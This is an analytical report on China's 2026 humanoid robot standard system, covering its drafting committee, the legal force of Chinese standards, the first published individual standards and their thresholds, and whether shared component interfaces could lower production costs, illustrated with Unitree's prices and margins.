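# Industrial and competitive effects of China's February 2026 humanoid robot standards

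## What did China release in February 2026, and what was it expected to do?

On 28 February 2026 a committee under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) released a framework of standards for humanoid robots, the *Standard System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence (2026 Edition)*. Humanoid robots have a roughly human shape and are built to do varied tasks under the control of AI software. Embodied intelligence, or embodied AI, is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine. China made about 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, some 90 percent of the world total, according to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. Within days of the release, Chinese state media quoted experts who expected the standard system to speed up development, cut production costs and open the way to mass commercial use.

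The industry at that point had many makers but few robots. Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister at MIIT, told a press conference on 21 January 2026 that China had more than 140 makers of complete humanoids and more than 330 models, according to the transcript in China Electronics News' *2025年工业和信息化发展成效显著* (2026). Sources differ on what the second figure counts. *China's first national standard system for humanoid robotics poised to spur industry* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua on 3 March, reports that all 330 models came out in 2025. Gasgoo's *MIIT Clarifies Next Key Priorities for Humanoid Robots* gives 330 as a running total. Zhang's wording could support either reading.

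Some 330 models shared a total of 12,800 robots, an average of fewer than 40 each. The average is crude, since a few models probably sell far better than the rest. A company that makes joints or hands has little reason to build a large production line if every customer wants a slightly different part in small numbers. *Humanoid robotics making big strides* (Guo, 2026) reports that executives at the February meeting said high-torque joints and dexterous hands had not yet reached stable economies of scale, which kept costs high. Zhang said the industry generally regards 2025 as its first year of mass production, though the average number of robots per model was low for that description.

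### A framework with six parts

In Chinese usage, a standard system organizes the standards for a field by subject, including those that already exist, those being drafted and those still needed. An individual standard is a single document containing definitions, requirements or test methods. A laboratory can check a product against an individual standard, but not against the system. For instance, the framework has a category for dexterous hands, and an individual standard in that category might specify the bolts and plug that connect a hand to a wrist, or a test of how much the hand can lift.

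Xia and Hu (2026), in *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布*, a report for the state broadcaster on the day of the release, described the six parts as follows.

| Part | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Foundational and common | General rules and guidance for the whole field |
| Brain-like and intelligent computing | The robot's "cerebrum and cerebellum", the handling of data over its whole life, and the training, running and deployment of AI models |
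| Limbs and components | Torso, arms, legs and feet, dexterous hands, and the modules for movement, sensing and communication |
| Complete machines and systems | The whole robot, its system software, and the fit between software and hardware |
| Applications | Development, operation and maintenance in particular settings |
| Safety and ethics | Safety and compliance over the industry's whole lifecycle |

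In Chinese robotics, "cerebrum" is common shorthand for the software that interprets a scene and plans what to do, and "cerebellum" is shorthand for the software that controls balance and movement.

An earlier version of the scheme had no separate part for computing. MIIT's founding plan for the committee, *工业和信息化部人形机器人标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, lists five parts: common foundations, safety, complete machines and key technologies, components, and applications. *Nation sets standards to propel humanoid robot industry toward mass production* (Ma, 2026) reported that the committee added a seventh working group, on data, in July 2026.

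At the same meeting, the committee also released a list of 52 standards to develop first and two initiatives, one on an identity system for humanoid robots and the other on the industry's safe development. *China's First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*, from SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards work, lists fourteen related projects and the stage each had reached. Officials had cancelled one, and the other thirteen were still between early research and approval. So the standard system was largely a plan for unfinished documents when it was released.

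### Who wrote it

MIIT set up the committee on 26 December 2025, two months before the release. More than half of its 76 members come from companies, all of them Chinese-owned, according to SESEC's *MIIT Establishes New Technical Committee for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*. MIIT's chief engineer, Xie Shaofeng, chairs the committee, and the Chinese Institute of Electronics runs its secretariat. Two of the five deputy chairs, Unitree founder Wang Xingxing and AgiBot co-founder Peng Zhihui, come from robot makers. Two more represent state-owned innovation centres in Beijing and Shanghai.

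SESEC's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the full membership, which includes most of the best-known Chinese humanoid makers, along with universities and research institutes. It also includes large technology companies such as Huawei, Xiaomi and Baidu, and a few likely buyers (China Southern Power Grid, the carmaker Chery and the retailer JD.com). The ministry seems to have widened the membership late, since the proposed roster had 65 names in November 2025, according to TechNode's *China unveils humanoid robot standards committee with members from Unitree, Zhiyuan, Xiaomi* (2025).

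Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) reports that over 120 research institutions, companies and industrial users took part in the drafting, which the committee organised.

The February document covers the whole country's industry, but it is not legally a national standard, even though these headlines call it "national". The committee's remit is sector standards, which rank below national ones. MIIT opened its draft guideline for a national standard system to public comment only in August 2026, with a target of at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Hong Kong's public broadcaster RTHK (2026).

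### What force a Chinese standard has

That legal sense comes from the National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), in force since January 2018. Three of the law's kinds of standard matter for humanoids.

Mandatory national standards set requirements that protect health, life and property, national security or the environment, or that meet the basic needs of economic and social management. The State Council, China's cabinet, approves these standards or authorises their approval. Nobody may make, sell or import a product that does not meet them.

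The national standardisation authority issues recommended national standards, marked GB/T. The law has the state "encourage" their adoption but does not require it. A ministry can issue a sector standard where an industry needs uniform requirements and no recommended national standard exists. Sector standards are also always recommended, not mandatory.

Voluntary standards can still bind a company in practice. A buyer can write one into a contract or tender. Under Articles 27 and 36, a company must also announce which standards it follows and make products that meet them, and it is liable under civil law if they do not. For example, a robot maker can ignore a recommended standard on joint connectors, but once it declares that it follows the standard, its joints must comply.

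The standard system itself does not bind companies, and most of the standards planned under it will be voluntary. The expected benefits therefore depend on whether companies choose to use them. Committee officials seem well aware of this. Yin Chengxin, who heads development planning in the committee's secretariat, said in an August 2026 interview with Yang (2026) that companies voluntarily adopt a standard when it solves a real difficulty, is workable and raises efficiency. Yin also said that the committee had begun research on several mandatory national safety standards, though these are still far from being issued. Ma reported that in July Ke Jixin, another MIIT vice-minister, had told the committee's plenary that standards must not remain on paper.

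### The claims of March 2026

Xinhua's 3 March article opens by citing "industry experts" who say the standard system will "accelerate technological iteration, reduce production costs and pave the way for mass commercialization". Iteration here means repeatedly building a version, testing it and replacing it with a better one.

Xinhua did not attribute that sentence to anyone. Further down, it quoted five people. Four are officers of the committee, namely Wang Xingxing, Peng Zhihui, deputy chair Jiang Lei from the Shanghai innovation centre, and secretary-general Liang Liang, whose name SESEC gives as Liang Jing. The fifth, Zhao Tongyang, founded the Shenzhen robot maker ENGINEAI, which also has a seat on the committee. In China Daily's news story of the same date, all six people whom Guo named either sit on the committee or work for a company that has someone there.

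The people making these forecasts were describing their own work at its launch, and Xinhua quoted no customers or outsiders who might have disagreed. The forecasts could still be right, since people who build robots know best where the parts fail to fit, and a committee without them would probably write poor standards. MERICS, a think tank in Berlin, was less optimistic about the prospects of many robot makers, writing that the new committee "may precipitate a cull".

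Liang, who gave the fullest reasoning, argued that costs would fall if makers agreed on common interfaces, performance figures and tests for the main components, because one supplier's part would then fit another company's robot. At present, a supplier of hands may have to rework its plug, software and test reports for each customer, and the customer's engineers have to do matching work on their side. A common interface would remove most of this work and let the supplier make one part in quantity instead of ten in small batches.

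This argument does not fully support the headline, though. In Xinhua's account, Liang named the costs of coordination and adaptation between companies. These are one part of the cost of producing a robot, and the article includes no figure for their share. Robot makers still have to make or buy the motors, screws and sensors. A large fall in production costs would have to come from the second step, longer production runs of common parts, which requires enough robot makers to buy the same part.

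Liang argued that common specifications would speed up development by steering research money towards the hard problems and away from "low-level redundant work". According to Guo, Wang Zhongyuan, who directs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, said that companies record and label their robots' training data in different ways, so developers cannot easily use each other's data and end up repeating work. Peng Zhihui made a similar complaint about touch sensors.

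Factories and hospitals that want humanoids have had no agreed rules on what the robots should be able to do there, how to fit them into the site, or how safe they have to be. Liang expected application standards, written for each setting, to fill that gap and move products from pilot projects into ordinary sales. In a television interview excerpted in China Daily's *Standards for humanoids will speed their use* (2026), he and Jiang said that safety standards should raise public trust, which should speed adoption. They called safety the most pressing need and also mentioned batteries, hardware reliability, and rules for when a robot may decide for itself and when a person should step in. Wang Xingxing also wanted safety standards, along with common definitions of tasks and common ways of scoring them.

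The same people attached some large caveats. Jiang told the February meeting that the industry was still in its infancy. It had gone "from zero to one", he said, and now had to get "from one to 10". He listed what stood in the way:

- uses scattered over many different settings
- high costs
- AI models that cope badly with situations they have not met before
- some core components that China still has to import
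- a shortage of training data, which he treated as critical

Standards could plausibly help with the first two, and with data if companies agree to share it. They seem less likely to help with the others. An agreed test can show that a model generalises poorly but can't fix the problem, and an interface standard won't give a factory the skill to grind precision screws. Zhao cautioned that humanoid robots have few mature suppliers, whereas every car part has dozens or even hundreds after nearly a century. Common interfaces might attract more suppliers, but only if there are enough orders to support them.

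According to Xinhua, committee experts said the standard system would promote the robots' "integration into households". In the television interview, however, Liang and Jiang asked the public not to expect too much in the short term. They said robots would struggle to work in ordinary homes until the industry had dealt with bottlenecks in data, computing power, AI models, hands and electronic skin.

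### The claims in testable form

As Xinhua worded them, the three claims have no dates or quantities, so almost any good year for the industry could seem to support them. They need more precise wording before evidence can count for or against them.

The framework can't produce any of these effects until an individual standard is published and companies design to it, so anything that improved earlier has another cause. Jiang said that the committee aimed to finish each standard within six months. A project begun on the day of the release and completed on schedule would have produced a standard at the end of August 2026, leaving about three months for results to show by early December. For most of the standards, that is too little time to prove the claims false, and an early success would also deserve a close look.

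The claim about speed is then that companies that design to a common standard release a robot that works better sooner, or with less engineering effort, than they did before or than rivals who ignore the standard. The number of new models is weak evidence either way, because China reached 330 without any standard system. It would count against the claim if developers kept duplicating each other's work after the standards appeared, or lost time redesigning around a rule that came too early.

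The standards could make a robot of given ability cheaper to build by letting suppliers sell the same part to several makers. The best evidence would be component costs before and after companies adopt an interface standard. Retail prices are a poor substitute because MERICS describes humanoid makers as burning money in a price war, which can lower prices without lowering manufacturing costs. According to the same report, costs must fall by at least half before humanoids are commercially viable, which gives a rough benchmark for any savings. If costs fall just as fast at companies that keep using proprietary parts, the standards are not the reason.

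Mass commercial use should mean that customers buy humanoids in large numbers to do useful work, and order more after trying them. Sales to laboratories, robot training centres and stage shows don't count, and nor do the "small-scale, single-point trials" in which most humanoids now work, according to MERICS. For the experts to be right, the standards would also have to play some part in the purchase, for example because a tender requires them or because a factory's safety manager accepts a test result that follows one. If sales take off but no buyer ever asks about a standard, which is quite possible, the experts would have been right about the market but wrong about the standards' effect on it.

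## Which individual standards exist so far?

By early December 2026, Chinese authorities had published at least fifteen standards that are relevant to humanoid robots. Six were in force, and companies were already applying a seventh. The other eight take effect on 1 April 2027. Only some of the fifteen came from the committee that wrote the standard system.

| Published | Subject | Kind of standard | In force |
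|---|---|---|---|
| By June 2026 | Benchmark tests for embodied AI (YD/T 6770) | Sector | 1 June 2026 |
| About the end of May 2026 | Management of humanoid robots over their whole life, with identity codes | Planned as a sector standard | Already in use |
| October 2026 | Technical requirements for humanoid robots in five parts (GB/T 48317), and simulation test platforms | Recommended national | 1 April 2027 |
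| 16 November 2026 | Joints, hands, training grounds, training data and intelligence grades (SJ/T 12353 to 12357) | Sector | 16 November 2026 |
| By November 2026 | Harmonic reducers, a type of joint gear (GB/T 12601 and GB/T 14118) | Recommended national | 1 April 2027 |

### From a project list to the first documents

SESEC's table of fourteen related projects shows roughly how far drafting had got when the committee published its list of 52 in February. Officials had put three drafts out for public comment, on systems built around large AI models, embodied AI systems in general, and platforms that generate training data. Drafters were still writing five other national documents, on data quality, interfaces for AI agents, trustworthiness, training grounds and evaluation. Two sector standards were waiting for approval, a third was in development, and two projects were still in early research.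 The remaining project, which would have graded the intelligence of embodied AI, had been cancelled.

Only one of the fourteen projects, a specification for managing humanoid robots from manufacture to scrapping, belonged to the MIIT committee. Most of the others belonged to the national subcommittee on AI standards or to the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI). The subcommittee's project numbers all begin with 2025, the year of the national plan they belong to, which means its projects started before the standard system existed.

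The benchmark standard took effect on 1 June. According to Economic Information Daily's *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善* (2026), it specifies how to set up the test environment, build a library of tasks, run the tests and calculate the scores, in simulation and in the real world. Two laboratories that follow it should be able to compare their results, which was hard when each developer chose its own tasks.

The committee's lifecycle specification came out at about the same time, together with an online platform for registering robots. Each humanoid gets a permanent 29-character code. Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) gives its structure: two characters for the country, four for the company, six for the model and seventeen for the individual robot.

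*人形机器人拥有“身份证”* (Zhou, 2026), published by Xinhua, describes a set of duties based on the code. Manufacturers must control quality through the whole process. Every humanoid sold or used in China must have an entry in the product information system. Repairers need authorisation to replace a key part, and must then link the new part to the code and retest the robot. Before a robot is recycled, its stored data must be wiped and its links to accounts and systems removed. Xie Shaofeng, the committee's chair, justified these duties by saying that without a reliable chain of data, it is hard to tell whether user error or a faulty product caused an accident.

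SESEC had listed the specification as a planned sector standard, and sector standards are always voluntary under the Standardization Law. If the final document kept that status, makers are not legally required to follow it, despite the word "must".

Companies nevertheless adopted it quickly. By 9 June, Zhou reported, the platform had issued codes to more than 28,000 robots, covering over 200 models from more than 100 companies. By comparison, MERICS counted about 12,800 humanoids made in China in 2025, and Economic Information Daily puts that year's shipments at about 17,000. Unitree had connected all its machines, and more than 30 leading makers and a group of cities including Beijing and Wuhan had signed agreements to extend the scheme. This is the best evidence so far that Chinese robot makers will follow a voluntary standard from the committee, although this one was easy to follow because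 a maker can register a robot without redesigning it.

### A national guideline still in draft

In July MIIT asked for comments on plans for more sector standards, including technical requirements for humanoids in electrical substations and home appliance factories, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots* (2026). These would belong to the applications part of the system, which covers requirements for particular kinds of site.

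The ministry's larger step that summer was the draft guideline for a national standard system, open for comment from 25 August to 23 September. The ministry wants more than 200 companies to promote and implement the 100 key standards due by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The draft covers the same six subjects as the committee's February document. It also defines a humanoid robot as an AI-driven "intelligent terminal" that has human-like form and abilities and can carry out complex tasks autonomously. Common rules are planned for grading robots' capabilities and for identity codes. The plans also include open interface protocols, rules for sharing data and a scheme for certifying compatibility, according to an editorial in the business outlet Yicai, *完善标准体系，引领人形机器人产业行稳致远* (2026).

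The final version seems late, or at least slow. At a press conference on 19 October, almost four weeks after comments closed, the head of MIIT's science and technology department said only that the ministry planned to release it, as Zhang Jiaqi (2026) reported in *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*. No report of a final text had appeared by early December.

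China will have to publish standards faster to reach its target of 100 by the end of 2028. Twelve of the fifteen published so far are specifically about humanoids. If all twelve count towards the target, China needs another 88, or about three and a half a month. It has published fewer than one and a half a month since the February release. The pace could well rise, because more than 100 humanoid standards are in development or early research in China and abroad, according to Xinhua.

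The target for companies is less strict, because a firm could count as "promoting" standards by training its staff in them, even if its robots don't meet them.

### The first six national standards

On 15 October the State Administration for Market Regulation, which oversees national standards, announced China's first six for humanoid robots. Five form a series of technical requirements. The state broadcaster's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026) says the series covers the make-up of the robot's body, its system architecture, and its required functions and performance.

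Zhuo (2026), in *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”*, an interview for Beijing Daily, illustrates the division of the series with a robot that has to pick up a cup of water from a table and hand it to someone sitting two metres away. The perception part covers seeing the cup and the person, decision and planning covers working out the route and steps, motion control covers walking there without falling, and task operation covers grasping the cup and handing it over. A general part supplies the terms and overall framework for the other four.

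The sixth standard covers simulation test platforms, the software developers use to test a virtual copy of a robot. It sets a common structure and common test methods, so companies testing at different times can run the same scenes under the same rules.

None of the six is mandatory. Economic Information Daily's *首批人形机器人国家标准发布* (2026) describes the parts on motion control and task operation as recommended national standards. According to TMTPost's *一批重要国家标准发布* (2026), the humanoid standards belong to a batch of 515 national documents, ten of which are mandatory. Li's *涉安全生产、高新技术等领域 一批国家标准发布* (2026) lists the subjects of those ten, which range from data security in connected cars to pressure cookers and do not include robots.

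Zhuo's interviewee was E Lei, who is responsible for standards at the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, the organisation that led the drafting of the motion control part. The interview gives these thresholds:

| What the robot does | Threshold | What it means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the state of its own joints and posture | At least 200 times a second (200 Hz) | A fresh reading every 5 milliseconds or sooner |
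| Computes the movement of its whole body | At most 20 milliseconds per cycle | At least 50 new solutions a second |
| Adjusts the motor in each joint | At most 1 millisecond per cycle (advice) | About 1,000 corrections a second |
| Walks on flat ground with no load | Top stable speed of at least 1 metre a second | An adult's stroll |
| Moves close to people | At most 0.5 metres a second (advice) | Half the speed of a stroll |
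| Grasps a rigid object with one arm | At least 90% success | Up to one failure in ten |
| Grasps a soft or fragile object | At least 85% success | Up to three failures in twenty |
| Moves a heavy object to a set place | 15 kilograms or more (advice) | Roughly a packed suitcase |
| Extracts and combines information | At least 95% accuracy | Up to one error in twenty |

A product can conform to a standard without meeting the entries marked as advice. Chinese standards use 应 ("shall") for requirements and 宜 ("should") for recommendations. The 20-millisecond limit is a "shall", while the 1-millisecond limit and the 15-kilogram load are each a "should", so a robot that can carry only 10 kilograms could still conform. Zhuo calls the limit of 0.5 metres a second a red line for safety but also a "suggested" maximum, so it is unclear whether that limit is a requirement.

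The first three figures concern balance. A robot on two legs is always starting to fall and has to correct itself. It measures where its limbs are, computes where they should go and drives the motors to move them there. A delay at any step means it acts on old information. At the minimum rates, it measures its body four times for every new whole-body solution it computes. E said that below 200 Hz a humanoid basically can't move, or moves so awkwardly that it can't work. So a robot that already walks well probably meets these minimums.

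E called the thresholds "a floor, not a ceiling", and some of them are very low. The walking requirement, for example, won't distinguish one leading robot from another. In August, Tiangong Ultra, a robot from his own centre, won a 100-metre race in 8.64 seconds, averaging more than 11 metres a second.

The grasping figures are closer to what a buyer would worry about, but they look modest for factory work. A robot that just meets the standard for rigid objects fails 100 times in a shift of 1,000 picks, and someone has to deal with each failure. Meeting the standard therefore doesn't make a robot ready for a production line, but it does give the buyer a number to start from. E pointed out that companies count "items sorted per hour" in different ways, so their advertised figures can't be compared.

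Such comparisons also require laboratories to test in the same way. A 90 percent success rate means little unless they agree on which objects the robot has to grasp, how the objects are placed and how many attempts count. A separate series of national standards will cover test methods, but its drafters held their first meeting only on 13 August 2026. Zhu (2026) reports in *人形机器人试验方法系列国家标准编制工作启动* that they began work on seven documents at once, including a general part and parts on perception, planning and motion control. The simulation standard already covers some of this, but a simulated hand's success in gripping an egg is weak evidence that a real hand can do it.

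### Who gets the credit for the national standards

Officials approved work on the technical requirements series in April 2025 (The Beijing News, *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development*, 2025), eight months before MIIT set up the committee and ten months before the standard system came out. The Beijing centre was already leading the motion control part and helping to lead the parts on perception, planning and task operation.

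The best-known standards that followed the standard system did not originate with it and would probably have appeared without it. If they lower costs or speed up development, that will be mainly because of the national drafting work that began in 2025. The committee may have helped at the end, since the Beijing centre is represented among its deputy chairs and a framework that groups existing projects under common headings can keep drafters from contradicting one another. But nothing in the published record suggests that the committee made the series arrive sooner.

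### Joints, hands and training data

The five sector standards that MIIT issued on 16 November (Announcement No. 30) took effect the same day. They are a better test of the committee because it is responsible for all of them. The financial website 中金在线 summarises the standards in *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (2026).

| Number | Subject | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SJ/T 12353-2026 | Training grounds | Layout, equipment, data collection, networks and safety at sites where robots practise tasks |
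| SJ/T 12354-2026 | Training data | Collection, labelling, quality checks, storage, exchange, use and deletion |
| SJ/T 12355-2026 | Intelligence grades | Levels L0 to L5, based on perception, decision-making, execution and interaction |
| SJ/T 12356-2026 | Electric joints | Interfaces, performance figures and test methods for joints in the torso, legs and elsewhere |
| SJ/T 12357-2026 | Dexterous hands | Design, testing, evaluation and delivery |

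Liang's argument about costs depends on the standards for joints and hands. Both deal with interfaces, and 中金在线 says the hand standard responds to mismatched connections that make it slow to fit a hand to a robot. The standards' effect depends on how specific they are. A standard that fixes the bolt pattern, the plug and the data protocol lets a customer swap one supplier's hand for another's. If it only lists what a supplier has to declare about its interface, the customer can compare hands more easily but still has to do the fitting.

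The grading standard resembles the L0 to L5 levels that carmakers use for automated driving. It could give buyers a quick way to describe what they want, but a single grade can hide uneven abilities, such as good vision and poor object handling.

The committee has taken up subjects that other bodies were already working on. Its standard for training grounds appeared while the national subcommittee on AI was drafting a guideline for embodied AI training grounds, and its grading standard for humanoids covers much the same subject as the cancelled national project. The overlap could cause trouble later because the law allows sector standards only where no recommended national standard exists. If the subcommittee's guideline becomes a national standard, someone will have to decide which of the two robot makers should follow.

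China has also revised two national standards for harmonic reducers. These compact gear sets in a robot's joints use a thin gear that bends slightly as it turns, which allows precise movement in a small space. GB/T 12601-2026 defines the terminology, and GB/T 14118-2026 sets product categories, quality requirements and test procedures so that makers and customers can agree on whether a reducer is good enough. The revisions are the first major update of either standard in more than thirty years, according to *China actualiza las normas sobre componentes clave de robots* (China.org.cn Spanish edition, 2026).

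Humanoids are one reason these gears matter more than they used to. The same article cites a forecast by China Insights Consultancy that Chinese shipments of harmonic reducers for robots will rise from 1.4 million in 2025 to 20.7 million in 2030. But the gears also go into ordinary industrial robots, and the standards for them are far older than the humanoid industry, so there is little reason to count the revision of those standards as an effect of the standard system.

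### Safety and ethics

In March, Liang and Jiang called safety the most pressing need. None of the fifteen published standards is mainly about the safety of people near a robot. The advice on speed near people comes closest. The lifecycle specification is mostly useful after an accident, for establishing who was responsible.

The most detailed rules on how robots should treat people come from another ministry's guidance for developers, not from a standard. On 30 November the Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethics guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots, a wider group than humanoids. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that robots should carry a prominent marker identifying them as robots, and must not imitate people in ways that could deceive anyone. A person must be able to take control of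 the machine and pause or stop it.

Wen (2026), in *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发*, reports that developers of robots for children, old people or people with disabilities should carry out a separate risk assessment and guard against over-reliance and emotional manipulation. Developers of long-term companion robots should assess how attached users may become and provide a way to end the relationship. They must not train or design these robots to lengthen use or deepen attachment. For robots that keep learning after release, developers must define which decisions the robot may make alone and when a person must confirm.

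A laboratory could check the identity marker or the stop function fairly easily, but rules on "effective" supervision and "excessive" dependence will stay hard to enforce until somebody writes tests for them. Those tests would fall under the safety and ethics part of the standard system.

### The six-month aim

Jiang said in March that the committee wanted to finish each standard within six months. The lifecycle specification met that aim if measured from the February meeting, when SESEC listed it as early research. It came out about three months later.

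It is harder to tell whether the November standards met the aim. They did if drafting began in mid-May or later, but if it began at the February meeting, they took eight and a half months. Even that is quick for five documents on parts and data that companies are still changing, and whether such speed is wise depends on how settled the designs are. If the lifecycle specification and all five November standards came from the list of 52, the committee still has 46 to write.

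National standards take longer. The technical requirements series took about eighteen months from approval to publication and will take effect nearly two years after approval. If the test methods begun in August 2026 also take eighteen months, they will be published around February 2028, ten months after the thresholds they are supposed to measure take effect.

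## Can common standards lower the cost of making a humanoid robot?

By early December 2026, the sector standards for joints and hands had been in force for less than three weeks, too short a time to change part prices. Their likely effect depends on how much of a robot's cost lies in parts that several makers could share, and how much cheaper those parts get in longer production runs. On fairly generous assumptions, a maker that buys its joints from suppliers could save about a quarter of its parts bill, while one that builds most of its own parts would save far less. Chinese humanoids became much cheaper between 2023 and 2025, before the standard system existed. At Unitree, the best-documented case, most of the price drop came from smaller robots and thinner profit margins.

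### The universal screw hole

E Lei of the Beijing innovation centre gave Zhuo much the same argument as Liang, comparing a standard to a car's "universal screw hole". Once the interface is the same everywhere, he said, a parts company doesn't have to study every vehicle, and its development and production costs come down.

Actuators, the units that move the joints, are the most expensive parts of a humanoid. Each usually combines a motor, a gearbox, sensors and drive electronics in one housing. If ten robot makers want ten different bolt patterns, plugs and control protocols, a supplier needs ten sets of drawings, tools and test rigs, and it pays for most of that before it sells any actuators. Suppose the tooling for one version costs 500,000 yuan. That adds 500 yuan to the cost of each actuator if the supplier makes 1,000 of them, but 50 yuan if it makes 10,000.

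Long runs also let workers get better at building the part and make it worthwhile to buy machines that would stand idle on a small order. A common interface makes it easier for the robot maker to change suppliers, because it can get quotes from several firms instead of relying on the one that tooled up for its unusual mounting. Besides avoiding the adaptation work that Liang wanted to remove, the robot maker's engineers may be able to skip some testing by accepting a supplier's results.

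McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* describes the industry as still in a "premodular phase". Most makers either build key parts themselves or develop them with a few partners, and each new robot requires another costly redesign. Suppliers hesitate to build dedicated production lines because orders are small, and orders stay small partly because the robots are expensive. McKinsey names three conditions for changing this: predictable orders over several years, stable designs for the main subsystems, and converging interface standards. It found none of them fully in place, and a standards committee can supply only the interface standards.

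Chen Jianyu, founder of the robot maker Robot Era, said the industry lacks high-performance standardised hardware, according to Gasgoo's *Humanoid Robots*. He gave cost control as one reason for developing everything in-house.

E's comparison leaves out the differences between joints. A hip has to be much stronger than a wrist. Matching screw holes let a customer swap one supplier's hip joint for another's, but suppliers can combine orders into long production runs only if makers also agree on a few common sizes and strengths. The November joint standard covers performance figures as well as interfaces, so it could help if those figures define common classes of joint.

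A Chinese gear maker reported in its draft Hong Kong prospectus (2026) that only two Chinese companies, itself included, had reached mass production of harmonic reducers for humanoids by the end of 2025. With so few competitors, suppliers could keep much of any saving as profit.

### What the parts cost

McKinsey divides what a maker pays for the parts of one humanoid roughly as follows. Wiring, cooling and other small items make up the rest.

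| Group of parts | Share of the parts bill |
|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% |
| Sensors and perception | 10–20% |
| Computers and control | 10–15% |
| Structure | 5–10% |
| Batteries | 5–10% |

Other estimates of actuators' share of the cost are similar but depend on the robot. RoboticsTomorrow's *Joint actuators* (2025) puts it at more than 30 percent for a high-specification humanoid with five-fingered hands and powerful chips, and more than 50 percent for some basic models without such hands. Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki (2026), in *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics*, give 50 to 70 percent. Huaxi Securities, cited in *财务数据背后，谁在掌握利润分配权？* (2025), forecasts that by 2030 roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push, will account for 19 percent of the value of a humanoid's parts, motors for 16 percent and reducers for 13 percent. These total 48 percent,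 so one half is a reasonable round figure for the parts that move the robot.

Estimates of the total bill vary much more. McKinsey estimates 30,000 to 150,000 dollars per robot and reports that many in the industry see less than 20,000 as the long-term target. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate 8,976 dollars for Unitree's G1, after examining its design and talking to its component manufacturers. The G1 is small and uses an unusually cheap kind of joint, which probably explains much of the gap.

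The most expensive parts are also the ones that makers are least willing to share. McKinsey expects structural parts, batteries and computers to move to outside suppliers first, and joints to follow more slowly, because joints largely determine how well a robot performs and makers want to keep control of them. A common battery interface would probably meet less resistance, but even halving the cost of batteries would reduce the total cost of parts by only 2.5 to 5 percent.

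### An illustrative calculation

A learning curve is a simple way to describe how cost falls as a factory makes more of the same thing:

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(n) is the cost of the nth, and b sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If cost falls by 20 percent with every doubling, then 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32.

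Suppose ten robot makers each order 1,000 actuators of their own design. The 20 percent rate is an assumption, but the order size is realistic. China's 2025 output averaged about 39 robots per model. If each robot has 28 joint actuators, McKinsey's count for the body of Tesla's Optimus, a year's output of an average model needs about 1,100 actuators.

Now suppose all ten makers accept the same actuator from one supplier. A single run of 10,000 replaces ten runs of 1,000, and the unit cost at the end of the run falls to 10^(−0.32), or about 0.48, of what it was. An actuator that cost 1,000 yuan now costs about 480, a fall of 52 percent. If actuators are half the parts bill, the whole bill falls by 26 percent.

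The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Illustrative case | Fall in cost of the shared part | Fall in the parts bill |
|---|---|---|
| Ten runs become one, 20% per doubling, actuators half the bill | 52% | 26% |
| The same, but two suppliers share the orders equally | 40% | 20% |
| The same as the first case, but only 10% per doubling | 30% | 15% |
| The same as the first case, but the maker buys only a tenth of its parts by value | 52% | 5% |

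Even the first case is probably too favourable. A supplier that makes ten similar actuators already carries some of its experience from one to the next, so it has less to gain from merging them. More practice for workers also doesn't lower the price of rare-earth magnets. The calculation also assumes that one supplier gets all the orders. If ten suppliers each made 1,000 of the standard actuator, none of them would have a longer run than before. Standards are supposed to bring both long runs and competition, but dividing the orders among more suppliers shortens each supplier's run, so buyers would probably do best with a handful of large suppliers.

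A company that already sells in volume gains less from sharing. Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, according to its prospectus (2026). If all 12,800 humanoids made in China that year had used Unitree's joints, the company would have made about 2.3 times as many joints. On the same curve, that would have cut the cost of each joint by 24 percent, less than half the saving for a small maker in the first case.

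### Unitree's prices fell much faster than its costs

Unitree's accounts separate the price of a robot from the cost of making it. *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (Li, 2026), a China Daily article, takes the average prices and two of the unit costs below from the company's filings. The gross margin is the share of the price left after the cost of making the robot. The first two margins come from *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (郑, 2026), and the last from KrASIA. The 2024 cost is calculated from that year's price and margin.

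| Period | Average price (yuan) | Gross margin | Average cost per robot (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 593,000 | 87.7% | 73,200 |
| 2024 | 260,000 | 69.3% | about 80,000 |
| First three quarters of 2025 | 167,000 | 62.9% | 62,200 |

Between 2023 and 2025 the average price fell by 426,000 yuan, or 72 percent, while the average cost fell by 11,000 yuan, or 15 percent. Cheaper production therefore accounts for less than 3 percent of the fall in price. Both declines happened before February 2026, so the standard system cannot have caused them.

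The 2023 average is also a weak starting point. It is based on five robots, all full-size H1s, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. In 2024 Unitree introduced the G1, which is about 1.3 metres tall, and sold 410 humanoids. The average dropped mainly because customers were buying a smaller and weaker machine. The H1, which cost 650,000 yuan at launch, was still selling for more than 500,000 yuan in mid-2026.

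The price of the G1 is a fairer comparison. The basic version's starting price fell 14 percent, from 99,000 yuan in 2024 to 85,000 in August 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues report a steeper drop, from more than 50,000 dollars before tax to 27,300 within about a year and a half, so the prices of other versions may have fallen much more. They estimate that Unitree still keeps 67 percent of the 27,300 dollars as gross margin.

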